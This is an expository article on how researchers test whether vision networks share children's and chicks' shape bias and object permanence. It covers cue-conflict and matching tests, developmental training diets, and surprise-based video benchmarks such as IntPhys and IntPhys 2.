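Chicks start with some preferences. Studies reviewed in *Origins of Knowledge* show that chicks with no experience of faces approach face-like patterns. Newly hatched chicks prefer points of light that move like a walking animal to points that move like the same animal rotating stiffly. They also prefer objects that start moving by themselves to objects that move only after something hits them.

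In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks raised in darkness came to prefer a stuffed hen to a box. The head and neck seemed to matter most, and the chicks didn't prefer the hen to a stuffed duck or polecat. This looks like a built-in preference for a rough animal form rather than a concept of a hen. In nature, it would direct a chick's attention to its mother, and the chick could then learn what she looks like through imprinting.

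The evidence from monkeys is mixed. Yoichi Sugita raised infant monkeys without letting them see any faces and reported in 2008 that they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues also raised monkeys this way and reported in 2017 that they hadn't developed the patches of visual cortex that normally respond to faces, although they had developed patches for other categories. These monkeys also looked at hands more than at faces.

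The two results conflict on whether monkeys prefer faces without having seen any. The brain scans are still strong evidence that a normal face area depends on seeing faces. But an innate preference could help the area develop by making young monkeys look at faces often, so a missing face area doesn't prove that nothing about faces is innate.

Pigeons show how far general learning can go. In 1964, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs that contained people, and the birds then sorted photographs they had never seen. Edward Wasserman's laboratory later trained pigeons to sort pictures of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, and these birds also generalised to new examples. Evolution can't have given pigeons a category for cars or chairs, so they must have learned these from the pictures. But they may not have learned the categories as people understand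 them, because ordinary photographs of cars also share colours, textures and backgrounds.

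## Testing whether a network goes by shape

Like the pigeons, a network that sorts photographs of cars correctly may be using something other than shape. To find out, researchers need objects whose shape suggests one answer and whose other features suggest another. This approach comes from studies of children's shape bias, the tendency to name an object by its shape rather than its texture, colour or size.

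### Shape in children's word learning

Psychologists still use versions of Landau, Smith and Jones's 1988 "dax" experiment, in which three-year-olds mostly extended a new word to objects of the same shape. Children who do this more often than chance have a shape bias. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake say in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) that the bias appears at around age two, applies to solid objects and grows stronger with visual and linguistic experience.

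One explanation is that children learn the bias from their first nouns. "Ball", "cup" and "spoon" each name things of similar shape, so a child who knows enough such words may expect the next one to do the same. In 2002, Linda Smith and colleagues taught 17-month-olds names for invented categories organised by shape. The children then applied other new names to objects of the same shape, which most children that age don't yet do.

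The rival explanation is that children already think of objects as belonging to kinds and treat shape as good evidence of an object's kind. If so, the bias shouldn't depend on naming. Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom reported in 2003 that three-year-olds also chose by shape when they were asked for an object of the same kind and heard no new name. This is only moderate evidence against the first explanation, because children that age could have carried the habit over from naming.

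Research on essentialism, the view that people think a category's members share a hidden nature, fits the second explanation better. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that even young children infer a thing's other properties from its category rather than its appearance. For these children, a thing's shape is a clue to its category that better information can override. The two explanations are compatible, since nouns could teach children which clue to use for kinds they already believe in. But a network could make the same choices as children without any idea of kinds.

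### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one familiar thing with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They used style transfer, which relies on an already trained network to detect features in images. A program adjusts a new picture until its features appear in the same places as in the cat photograph and tend to occur together as they do in the elephant skin, regardless of position.

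The test has 1,200 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. People see each one for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then choose a category. The networks have usually learned the 1,000 narrow categories of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. Researchers therefore average a network's probabilities for labels such as "Indian elephant" and "African elephant" to get a score for "elephant", and count the highest of the 16 scores as its answer. Then

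shape bias = shape choices / (shape choices + texture choices)

Adults score about 0.96 on shape bias. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks typically score between 0.2 and 0.4, and that children aged four to six choose the shape on about 88% of the pictures that count.

The formula ignores every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. The table shows two invented networks that each classify 200 pictures.

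| | Shape | Texture | Other | Shape bias | Shape choices out of all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 70 | 110 | 20 | 0.39 | 35% |
| Network B | 30 | 5 | 165 | 0.86 | 15% |

Network B's shape bias is close to the human level, but it recognises neither cue in 165 of the 200 pictures. It also names the shape less than half as often as Network A.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape choices and 2% texture choices gets the same shape-bias score as one with 80% and 20%. They also show that damaging a network can raise its score. As they stored networks' weights with fewer bits, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while shape bias rose. In a plot in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026), the shape and texture choices of a network whose classification layer had never been trained vary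 erratically from one category to the next.

The shape-bias score also depends on which labels are allowed, and limiting them to the test's own categories can by itself more than double it. Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained convolutional networks named the shape on 4% of the pictures and the texture on 21% when all 1,000 labels were allowed. With the restricted set, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages correspond to shape biases of 0.16 and 0.40.

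The pictures are often unclear as well. In one, a bear's shape is hard to make out under the texture of a clock. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture. Someone who can't tell what the texture is is unlikely to choose it, so people's high shape score may come partly from textures they couldn't identify.

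A study that uses this test should report the numbers of shape, texture and other answers separately, because a rise in shape bias is good evidence of better shape recognition only if the number of shape answers also rises.

### A test closer to the one for children

Tartaglini and colleagues adapted the children's task for networks as a match-to-sample test. Each trial has an anchor picture, a second picture with the anchor's shape but another texture, and a third with the anchor's texture but another shape. The researchers record the activity each picture produces in the last layer before the output layer, then calculate whether the second or third picture's activity is closer to the anchor's. The trial counts as a shape choice if the second picture is closer. The test needs no labels and leaves out no trials, so it also works for untrained networks and unfamiliar objects.

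The first test used the cue-conflict pictures, but the texture in the background was gradually faded to white until texture remained only inside the object. With the original backgrounds, a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, chose the shape on 2% of trials. With white backgrounds, it chose the shape slightly more often than the texture. Vision transformers and a network trained on video from a child's head-mounted camera rose to between 70% and 80% shape choices. A ResNet-50 trained without labels by a method called DINO reached nearly 100%.

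An untrained ResNet-50 also strongly favoured shape, which suggests that the preference came from something simpler than recognition. The anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so they had many pixels in common. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, every network still chose the shape match more often than chance, but their scores varied more.

Their last experiment combined 16 unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures to make 256 objects. Each object had 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, which gave 57,600 trials. The networks chose the shape less often than with familiar objects, and some favoured texture when the objects were large. With the objects in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 chose the shape close to 50% of the time. The trained ResNet-50 and both trained transformers chose the shape more often than their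 untrained versions, so they had learned some preference for shape that carried over to new objects.

### Why the tests disagree

The background explains much of the disagreement. In the cue-conflict pictures, elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat, so the picture contains far more texture than a real cat would. Convolutional networks pool evidence from every position, including the background. When Tartaglini and colleagues ran the faded pictures through the original classification procedure, the supervised networks showed much the same pattern as in the matching test. For these networks, then, changing the pictures mattered more than changing the task.

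The two tests also measure different things. A classification depends on the final layer, which may give little weight to shape even if the layer before it represents shape well. The matching test skips the final layer, but it counts whichever match is more similar to the anchor as the network's choice, however small the difference. If the shape match has a similarity of 0.71 to the anchor and the texture match 0.70, the trial counts fully as a shape choice.

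The matching test with unfamiliar objects in random positions is the fairer comparison with children. Like the children's task, it keeps the texture inside the object and doesn't depend on which categories the learner already knows. It is still easier in one respect, because the shape match has exactly the same outline and size as the anchor, whereas a dax could be larger or smaller. A better version would vary size and viewpoint within each trial.

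The cue-conflict test has the advantage that adults and networks classify the same pictures. Even when texture fills the background, people go by shape and standard networks don't. However, the people answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's outline. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suggest that these icons made people more likely to choose by shape, especially when they were unsure. Repeating the experiment with written category names would show how much the icons affected the answers.

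### Removing shape or texture

A network might follow texture when the cues conflict but depend on shape for ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues tested this by damaging one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measuring how much of their accuracy people and networks kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 by 3 grid breaks up the overall shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also breaks up the parts. To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges.

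| Accuracy kept after damage | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Fine shuffling reduced performance the most, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape rather than texture. But fine shuffling may simply damage the images more than smoothing does.

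Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. They describe every picture with a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is then

1 − J(damaged) / J(original)

If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. The researchers compared blurring with a warp that distorts objects' shapes. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

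This improves on comparing arbitrary settings, but the scale depends on its features, which may miss losses that affect a network. Blur also weakens edges, not only texture. In Jiang and colleagues' own check, the blurred pictures kept only 57% of the original score on one measure of edges. So it is still unsettled whether standard convolutional networks depend more on texture or on local shape. It is clearer that people cope better with damaged pictures, since they kept more of their accuracy than the basic ResNet-50 under every change Burgert and colleagues made.

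### Training on images that sharpen with age

Newborns see a blurred, pale world with little contrast, while networks usually train on sharp photographs from the start. Lu and colleagues tested whether this difference contributes to texture bias. Part of their motivation came from children born with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Even after surgery, these children can have lasting trouble recognising how the parts of something are arranged. Lu and colleagues think this is probably because the children missed part of the normal, slow development of vision. That is plausible, but children with dense cataracts miss nearly all early experience of patterns, so their difficulties don't show that blurred early vision in particular is useful.

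The researchers combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a program that alters a network's training images. They call it a developmental visual diet, or DVD. It changes three things as the network "ages":

- Acuity: the program blurs the images heavily at first and gradually reduces the blur.
- Colour: it mixes each image with a grey copy and gradually increases the share of colour.
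- Contrast: it removes faint patterns and gradually lets more of them through.

The contrast step treats an image as a sum of striped patterns of different widths. Wide stripes carry the broad layout and narrow ones the fine detail. The program deletes every pattern whose strength is below the threshold

T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P is the strength of the strongest pattern, C is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, t is age in months, and β and λ are settings the researchers choose. In one version, β is 0.0001 and λ is 150. If C is 0 at birth, the program removes anything weaker than a ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern. When C reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the program removes nothing.

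The main experiment trained ResNet-50 networks on 1.5 million photographs. A network trained on sharp images had a shape bias of 0.34 and classified 62.99% of ordinary photographs correctly. The three DVD versions differ mainly in how quickly they age. DVD-P, which ages fastest, had a shape bias of 0.70 and a slightly higher accuracy of 65.03%. DVD-B scored 0.83 and lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. DVD-S, which ages most slowly and which the researchers chose to favour shape over accuracy, scored 0.90. So a network can gain a lot of shape bias without losing accuracy, but the highest scores come with lower accuracy.

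These scores are medians over the 16 categories, which can hide failures. If a network scored 0.95 in nine categories and 0.2 in the other seven, its median would be 0.95 and its mean 0.62. Most of the scores also come from a single training run.

Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three changes to find out which part of the diet mattered. Shape bias was 0.73 with contrast development alone, 0.41 with acuity alone, 0.44 with acuity and colour, and 0.85 with all three. Each figure comes from one run, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is probably too large to be due to chance. DVD-B scored 0.83 in one analysis and 0.85 in another.

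Blur may matter more than these results suggest. In natural photographs, stripes ten times narrower have roughly a hundredth of the power, so a threshold that removes weak patterns removes mostly fine detail. The contrast step therefore works partly as a blur that adapts to each picture. All the networks, including the one trained on sharp images, were also trained with some random blur, which could make the effect of acuity look smaller. Lu and colleagues repeated DVD-B without the random blur and got similar results, but the relevant comparison is between acuity alone and sharp images.

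Another control used the same range of acuity, contrast and colour but shuffled the order, so the images no longer improved steadily. Over three runs, networks trained in the natural order had a clearly higher shape bias than the shuffled ones from a simulated age of 20 months onwards. This is good evidence that the order itself matters. The result is a little surprising, because training in the natural order ends on sharp images, which might have brought back the networks' preference for texture.

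In DVD-B, shape bias was already strong by a simulated 20 months, which the researchers compare with children's shape bias at about age two. The match is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because the researchers chose to count one pass through the training images as two months, and a different choice would have changed the simulated age.

Lu and colleagues also used the DVD-B settings on eight architectures besides ResNet-50, six convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and shape bias rose substantially in all of them. It also rose with two other image collections and with two self-supervised training objectives.

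### What raises the score

Architecture is probably not the main cause of low shape bias, because ResNet-50 can score 0.34 or 0.90 depending on its training images. Burgert and colleagues also found that modern training raised the accuracy ResNet-50 kept after fine shuffling from 28% to 62%, about the same as their vision transformer. Architecture still makes some difference, since two other convolutional networks, EfficientNetV2 and ConvMixer, kept only 42% and 44% despite up-to-date training.

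Augmentation, the random alteration of training images, seems to matter more. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith concluded in 2020 that texture bias comes mostly from augmentation and the training objective. Blur and colour changes make fine texture a less reliable cue, so training with them favours the use of shape. This may be why the DINO network did so well in the matching test. Very small crops may do the opposite by cutting off most of an object's outline, which is why Lu and colleagues avoided them.

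Stylised training is a more extreme version of the same idea. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings but kept their labels. Texture then no longer predicts the label, so the network has to use something else. This raises shape bias a great deal. But the training pictures and the cue-conflict pictures are both made with style transfer, so the network is tested on images similar to those it was trained on.

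Blurring the test pictures can raise a network's shape bias without further training. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) did this with an already trained network, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, and its shape bias rose from 0.60 to 0.96, the same as people's. The table also gives accuracy across 17 sets of altered pictures and κ, which measures whether two respondents make their errors on the same pictures.

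| | Shape bias | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.87 | 0.26 | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 71% |

The image generator Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. This can explain most of its advantage, since shrinking the test pictures in the same way raised OpenCLIP's score to 0.91. Some researchers had instead credited Imagen's high score to its having learned to produce pictures rather than only label them.

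Blurring the test pictures removed texture and also made OpenCLIP's errors more like people's. Wolff and colleagues argue that the human eye and early visual system filter out fine detail in a similar way when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. If so, part of the gap between networks and people comes from giving networks sharper pictures than the people could see. A fair comparison should therefore include blurred test pictures. If blurring alone closes the gap, researchers have little reason to credit a new architecture or objective.

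This table dates from February 2026, and all the networks in it are from earlier years. Kim and colleagues' comparison from March also covers older networks, so these scores don't show how the large models released in 2026 compare.

The evidence on whether language leads networks to favour shape is mixed. CLIP, which learns from captions, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' experiment, but it also trained on 400 million pictures, so the resemblance may come from the amount or variety of its data. Networks trained without labels or captions, such as DINO, can also favour shape strongly. So a network doesn't need nouns to acquire a preference for shape, though this doesn't show how children acquire theirs.

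### Whether a high score means seeing the whole shape

A network could recognise a cat from the shape of its ear without registering where the ear is in relation to the legs. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. One arrangement forms a wolf, for example, and the other an elephant. An image generator produces both at once by repeatedly adjusting the pieces so that each arrangement looks more like its intended animal.

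A network gets a pair right only if it names both animals correctly. With nine possible animals, guessing succeeds on one pair in 81. A network can't pass by listing the pieces, because both animals in a pair have the same ones. Doshi and colleagues also tested networks that can see only small patches of a picture, and these got at most 5.5% of the pairs right, so features at the joins between neighbouring pieces weren't enough either.

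Stylised training raised networks' shape bias but barely changed their scores on this test, if at all. Training on images with small, deliberately misleading alterations had the same result. Across 86 networks, the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. A high shape bias is therefore only partial evidence that a network uses whole shapes.

Networks with similar accuracy on ImageNet scored very differently. A vision transformer trained on labels got 17 of the 72 pairs right, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, got 56. DINOv2, a transformer that learned without labels or text, got 44. A network can therefore do well without language, but the experiment doesn't isolate what good performance does require, because these networks also trained on different pictures.

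Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. In the middle layers of DINOv2, they stopped each patch of the picture from exchanging information with patches more than one or two steps away, and performance on the anagrams collapsed. Blocking the exchange between nearby patches instead hardly changed it. This is strong evidence that the network combines distant parts of the picture, as recognising a whole shape requires.

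Lu and colleagues used a different test, in which the elements of a scene form a hidden shape, such as the buildings of a medieval village arranged to look like a cat. The test has 6,874 pictures covering 16 shapes and 11 kinds of scene. DVD-S identified the hidden shape in 36.21% of them, compared with 8.71% for a ResNet-50 trained on sharp images and 14.32% for one with stylised training. In its representations, DVD-S also grouped the pictures by hidden shape, while the stylised network grouped them by scene.

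This is better evidence that the diet changes what a network learns than a shape bias score is, because the stylised network also has a high shape bias and still did poorly. But DVD-S missed the shape in almost two-thirds of the pictures, and according to Lu and colleagues, people see such shapes easily. Part of its advantage may also come from being less sensitive to fine detail, much as squinting helps a person see a hidden figure. Testing the DVD networks on the anagrams would help check this, because both pictures in an anagram pair contain the same detail.

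The best general-purpose model in the same test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, named the shape in 21.24% of the pictures. Lu and colleagues say they prompted the general-purpose models to look for the shape, but in the prompt they print, they only tell the model to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. A model that could recognize both a village and a cat might reasonably have answered with the village. The general-purpose models' scores are therefore weak evidence about what they can recognize.

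### Extending new words

The dax experiment was about learning a new name, which none of these tests requires a network to do. Tür and colleagues returned to that task with five models that take both pictures and text. They generated pictures of 90 things, some familiar, some hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and some invented. They gave each thing a made-up name such as "blomwich", then altered its picture in up to 20 steps, for instance by deforming the shape, removing parts or changing the texture. The models and 30 adults rated on a scale of 1 to 7 whether the original and altered versions could share the name.

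The models' ratings largely agreed with people's about which changes matter, with correlations ranging from about 0.69 to 0.93. Adding parts, removing parts and deforming the shape lowered the ratings most, and changes of colour or texture lowered them much less. By this measure, the models have something like a human shape bias for new objects.

A model can rank changes much as people do and still apply a new word to many things that people would exclude. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people rejected the name, with an average rating below 3, while most models still gave ratings between 4 and 6. Some of this difference may come from a general tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one model, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects, it still gave a 6 in 30% of cases. In a checked sample of the more complex alterations, 18% of the generated pictures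 were faulty, but people and models rated the same pictures.

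## Testing whether a network expects hidden objects to persist

People expect an object to keep existing when it is out of sight, which psychologists call object permanence. Jean Piaget tested babies for it by hiding a toy while they watched. Those under about eight months didn't search for the toy, so he concluded that object permanence develops at eight or nine months. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, call his finding highly replicable, but also cite later studies that found signs of object permanence in the first few months of life.

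Piaget's task may underestimate young babies, because a baby who searches has to remember the hiding place and plan a reach. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided this problem by measuring how long five-month-olds looked at possible and impossible events. The babies first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped where it would touch the box. In the impossible event, the screen swung all the way over, as if the box had vanished. Babies looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected the hidden box to still be there.

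This method, called violation of expectation, compares reactions to a possible and an impossible event. A baby might also look longer at an event because it is new or has more movement. The repeated swings at the start address novelty, since the babies had already seen the full swing many times and the shorter one was new. To check for a preference for movement, the experimenters showed other babies the same two swings with the box beside the screen, out of its path. These babies didn't look longer at the full swing.

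Critics replied that babies sometimes prefer a familiar event to a new one if they haven't completely lost interest in it, which could explain the result. But this doesn't easily explain the results from babies who saw the box beside the screen, because the full swing was just as familiar to them. Other experiments also support the original interpretation. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, cite one with two screens. Babies aged two and a half months looked longer when an object went behind one screen and came out from behind the other without crossing the gap between them.

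Looking time is a noisy measure, though, so a study that finds no difference is weak evidence that an expectation is missing. Szabó, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Young domestic chicks spontaneously represent the absence of objects*, measured looking time in 27 eight-day-old chicks. The chicks looked for 15.4 seconds when an object had vanished from behind a screen and 12.7 seconds when they had seen it leave. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.078), although chicks do much better in tests that let them search for the object.

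### Chicks raised where the rule was false

In Wood and colleagues' controlled-rearing study, eight chicks spent their first four days with one virtual object that moved around an empty virtual room, where nothing hid it. In tests starting on the fifth day, two screens rose when a chick approached the object, one on each side of it. On some trials the object moved behind one of the screens, and on others a screen slid across to cover the object, then slid back with the object still behind it. The object stayed hidden for two minutes.

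The chicks had never seen anything hidden before the tests began. Each completed more than 700 trials, enough to analyse every bird separately. In the first minute, all eight spent more time by the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven did so when the screen had moved.

The researchers then raised eight more chicks with an object that went behind one of two screens thousands of times. It always came back from behind the same screen for four of the chicks and from behind the opposite screen for the other four, which no continuous path could explain. Both rules were equally regular, so a learner that only picked up what usually happens would have learned whichever one it saw. In the tests, the screens stayed up and the object didn't return. All eight chicks spent more time in the first minute by the screen where the object had disappeared.

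Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence is an inductive bias, because it lets chicks go beyond what they have seen and limits what they can learn. The bias behaves like a prior belief so strong that thousands of counterexamples don't overturn it. The researchers suggest that waves of activity in the retina before hatching help create it, and that an early critical period may then fix it.

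Chicks could produce part of this result by following a simpler rule of going where they last saw the object, which would lead them to the same screen in either world. The trials with a sliding screen are better evidence against this rule because the object was last visible in the middle of the room. But the chicks raised with impossible events didn't get these trials, and even in them, a chick could succeed by following whichever screen had covered the object.

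The data also don't fully support the claim that object permanence develops before hatching. The chicks had already watched an object move smoothly for four days before their first test. Wood and colleagues cite earlier work in which chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped developed impaired object permanence. So the bias seems to depend on seeing smooth motion, even though chicks keep it when the jumps are hidden.

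### Replacing looking time with prediction error

Researchers test networks by measuring how badly they predict a video, and they call this prediction error "surprise". The procedure has five steps:

1. Make two videos that match except that one contains an impossible event.
2. Give the network a few frames, called the context, and have it predict the frames that follow.
3. Measure the difference between the prediction and what the video actually shows.
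4. Move along the video, repeat this, and combine the errors into one score.
5. Count the pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher score. Guessing gives 50%.

For a network that predicts representations rather than pixels, the surprise at time t is

Sₜ = ‖p(f(context)) − g(next frames)‖₁

Here f turns the context into a representation, p predicts the representation of the next frames, and g computes their actual representation. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences.

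The possible and impossible videos must be matched carefully, or a network can tell them apart by some irrelevant difference. Piloto and colleagues take two possible videos that share a frame, cut both at that frame and swap the endings to make two impossible ones. Every frame, and every pair of neighbouring frames, then appears equally often in possible and impossible videos.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) uses sets of four videos for the same purpose. In one set, a ball either rolls straight on or changes direction, on a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle. The possible videos are those in which the ball rolls straight on along the clear path or changes direction on the blocked one. A network that always has more trouble predicting a change of direction gets the clear-path pair right and the blocked-path pair wrong.

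The choice of context and the method of combining errors can still determine the result. Suppose a ball rolls behind a wall. In the possible video it comes out the other side, and in the impossible one it never does. The table gives invented surprise scores for a network tested with a long and a short context.

| | Possible, long context | Impossible, long context | Possible, short context | Impossible, short context |
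|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls into view | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ball is behind the wall | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ball should come out | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Next second | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Last second | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With the long context, the maximum error correctly identifies the impossible video, but the average error picks the possible one. The network's error rises when the ball fails to appear, but a moving ball is harder to predict than an empty path, so the possible video keeps accumulating extra error until it ends. With the short context, the network no longer has the frames in which the ball rolled behind the wall, so it can predict an empty path but not the ball's return. Both methods then wrongly judge the possible video to be the impossible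 one.

A tester should choose the context length and the scoring method using videos separate from the test videos, as with the choice of network layer in RSA. Many published scores don't meet this standard. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) chose the context length that gave each network its best result on each physical property. They say this shows the best performance a network can reach. Using one context length throughout lowered the scores.

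### Programs with objects built in

The most direct way to make a program expect hidden objects to persist is to build that expectation in. Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, did this with a program called ADEPT. A network finds the objects in each image and describes them roughly, as thin blocks or rounded blobs. ADEPT keeps many guesses about where every object is, including hidden ones. A physics engine, like those in video games, predicts how the objects in each guess will move, and the program gives more weight to the guesses that fit the next image.

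ADEPT measures surprise as −log p, where p is the probability of the new image given the current guesses. An image with a probability of 0.5 scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 scores 6.9. The program also allows a tiny chance that an object appears, vanishes or changes speed for no reason, because otherwise an impossible event could leave it with no usable guesses.

Smith and colleagues tested ADEPT on eight scenarios based on infant experiments, including the swinging screen and the two separate screens. ADEPT did better than chance on all eight, and none of the models without explicit objects did better than chance on all eight. This shows that built-in objects and physics are enough to pass such tests, but it can't show how a learner might acquire object permanence, because ADEPT's physics engine already keeps hidden objects in existence.

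PLATO, a model built by Piloto and colleagues at DeepMind, is designed to represent a scene as separate objects but has to learn how they behave. It describes each object in a frame with 16 numbers and learns to predict those numbers for the next frame. The researchers compared it with two "flat" models that described the whole scene with a single list of numbers. One used 16 numbers and the other used 128, as many as PLATO uses for eight objects. The 128-number model also had about four million more weights in the part that makes predictions.

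PLATO had clearly higher errors for impossible events in all five kinds of test, including continuity and object persistence. It could learn this from as little as 28 hours of video. Neither flat model beat chance. This is good evidence that separate object descriptions help when a network is small and has little training.

But PLATO also had help that no baby gets. The dataset supplied the exact outline of every object in every frame and marked which object was which from one frame to the next, and keeping track of that is a large part of object permanence. Piloto and colleagues say that a network can also learn to find the outlines from images, but the main comparison doesn't depend on that ability.

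### Learning from ordinary video

V-JEPA, a network from Meta, has no built-in concept of objects. It trains on ordinary videos with large parts hidden, and learns to predict representations of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. A slowly updated copy of its own encoder computes these target representations from the full video. Predicting representations lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves.

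Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three collections of video pairs without training it on any of them. It identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage.

The researchers also tested 20 untrained networks to check whether the architecture or some flaw in the videos could explain these scores. For object permanence, they compared the untrained networks with five trained copies of a smaller V-JEPA.

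| Object permanence | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | 51.4% | 85.7% |
| GRASP | 54.1% | 70.7% |
| InfLevel-lab | 52.5% | 72.1% |

Training clearly made the difference, but on GRASP, the trained networks were no better than untrained ones at detecting when solid objects passed through each other or when an object stayed still after something hit it.

Another control, VideoMAEv2, also fills in hidden parts of videos but predicts pixels. It did only slightly better than untrained networks, and Garrido and colleagues conclude that predicting learned features is the key. Later results weaken that conclusion. Bordes and colleagues tested Cosmos, a video generator they class as a pixel predictor, and it scored 85% on the same IntPhys pairs. Cosmos differs from VideoMAEv2 in other ways, such as being trained to predict the future, but its score shows that V-JEPA's objective isn't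 the only one that works.

V-JEPA can learn from much less video than it usually gets. Garrido and colleagues' largest single source of training video was 15 years of online tutorials. Trained on a random 128 hours of it, the network still chose correctly in more than 70% of IntPhys pairs for every property. But it went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of video. The result shows that a small variety of scenes can be enough, but not that the network learns as fast as a baby.

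On IntPhys's larger test set, V-JEPA made fewer errors than people. For object permanence, it got 0.28% of pairs wrong, compared with 12.5% for people. When it judged videos one at a time, its error rate was 19.2%, compared with 24% for people. Scoring by the average worked better for pairs, but it raised the network's error rate on single videos from 19.2% to 38.3%, because scenes differ in how hard they are to predict.

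### A harder test

Bordes and colleagues made IntPhys 2 because networks had nearly solved IntPhys. IntPhys 2 has 1,416 videos with realistic scenery. The camera often moves, so an object can go out of view when the camera turns away. Objects also stay hidden for longer than in IntPhys. The table gives each system's accuracy on both benchmarks.

| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
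| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |

People scored 96.4% on IntPhys 2, although they had to rate each video separately. The networks' scores are also the best of several runs with different settings. V-JEPA scored somewhat higher on the object permanence videos alone, 63% when the camera was still and 68% when it moved, but these subsets are small.

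One explanation for the fall is limited memory. V-JEPA processes clips of three or four seconds, while the videos last about ten, so the frames that showed the object may have dropped out of its context by the time the object should reappear. Bordes and colleagues partly favour this explanation. If it is right, the low scores show that the network can't retain the evidence for long enough, and are weaker evidence of what it expects over shorter periods. Testing the same scenes with shorter hiding times would distinguish a memory limit from a failure to expect hidden objects to persist.

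Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026) later reported higher scores in *GEOPHYS*, using four networks trained only on still images. They fed each frame through a network separately and measured how irregularly its representation changed from frame to frame, for example through sudden jumps. They then picked the video with the more irregular changes as the impossible one. On IntPhys 2, individual networks scored between 58.8% and 61.7%, a majority vote scored 77.5%, and choosing the answer of whichever network was most confident scored 93.3%.

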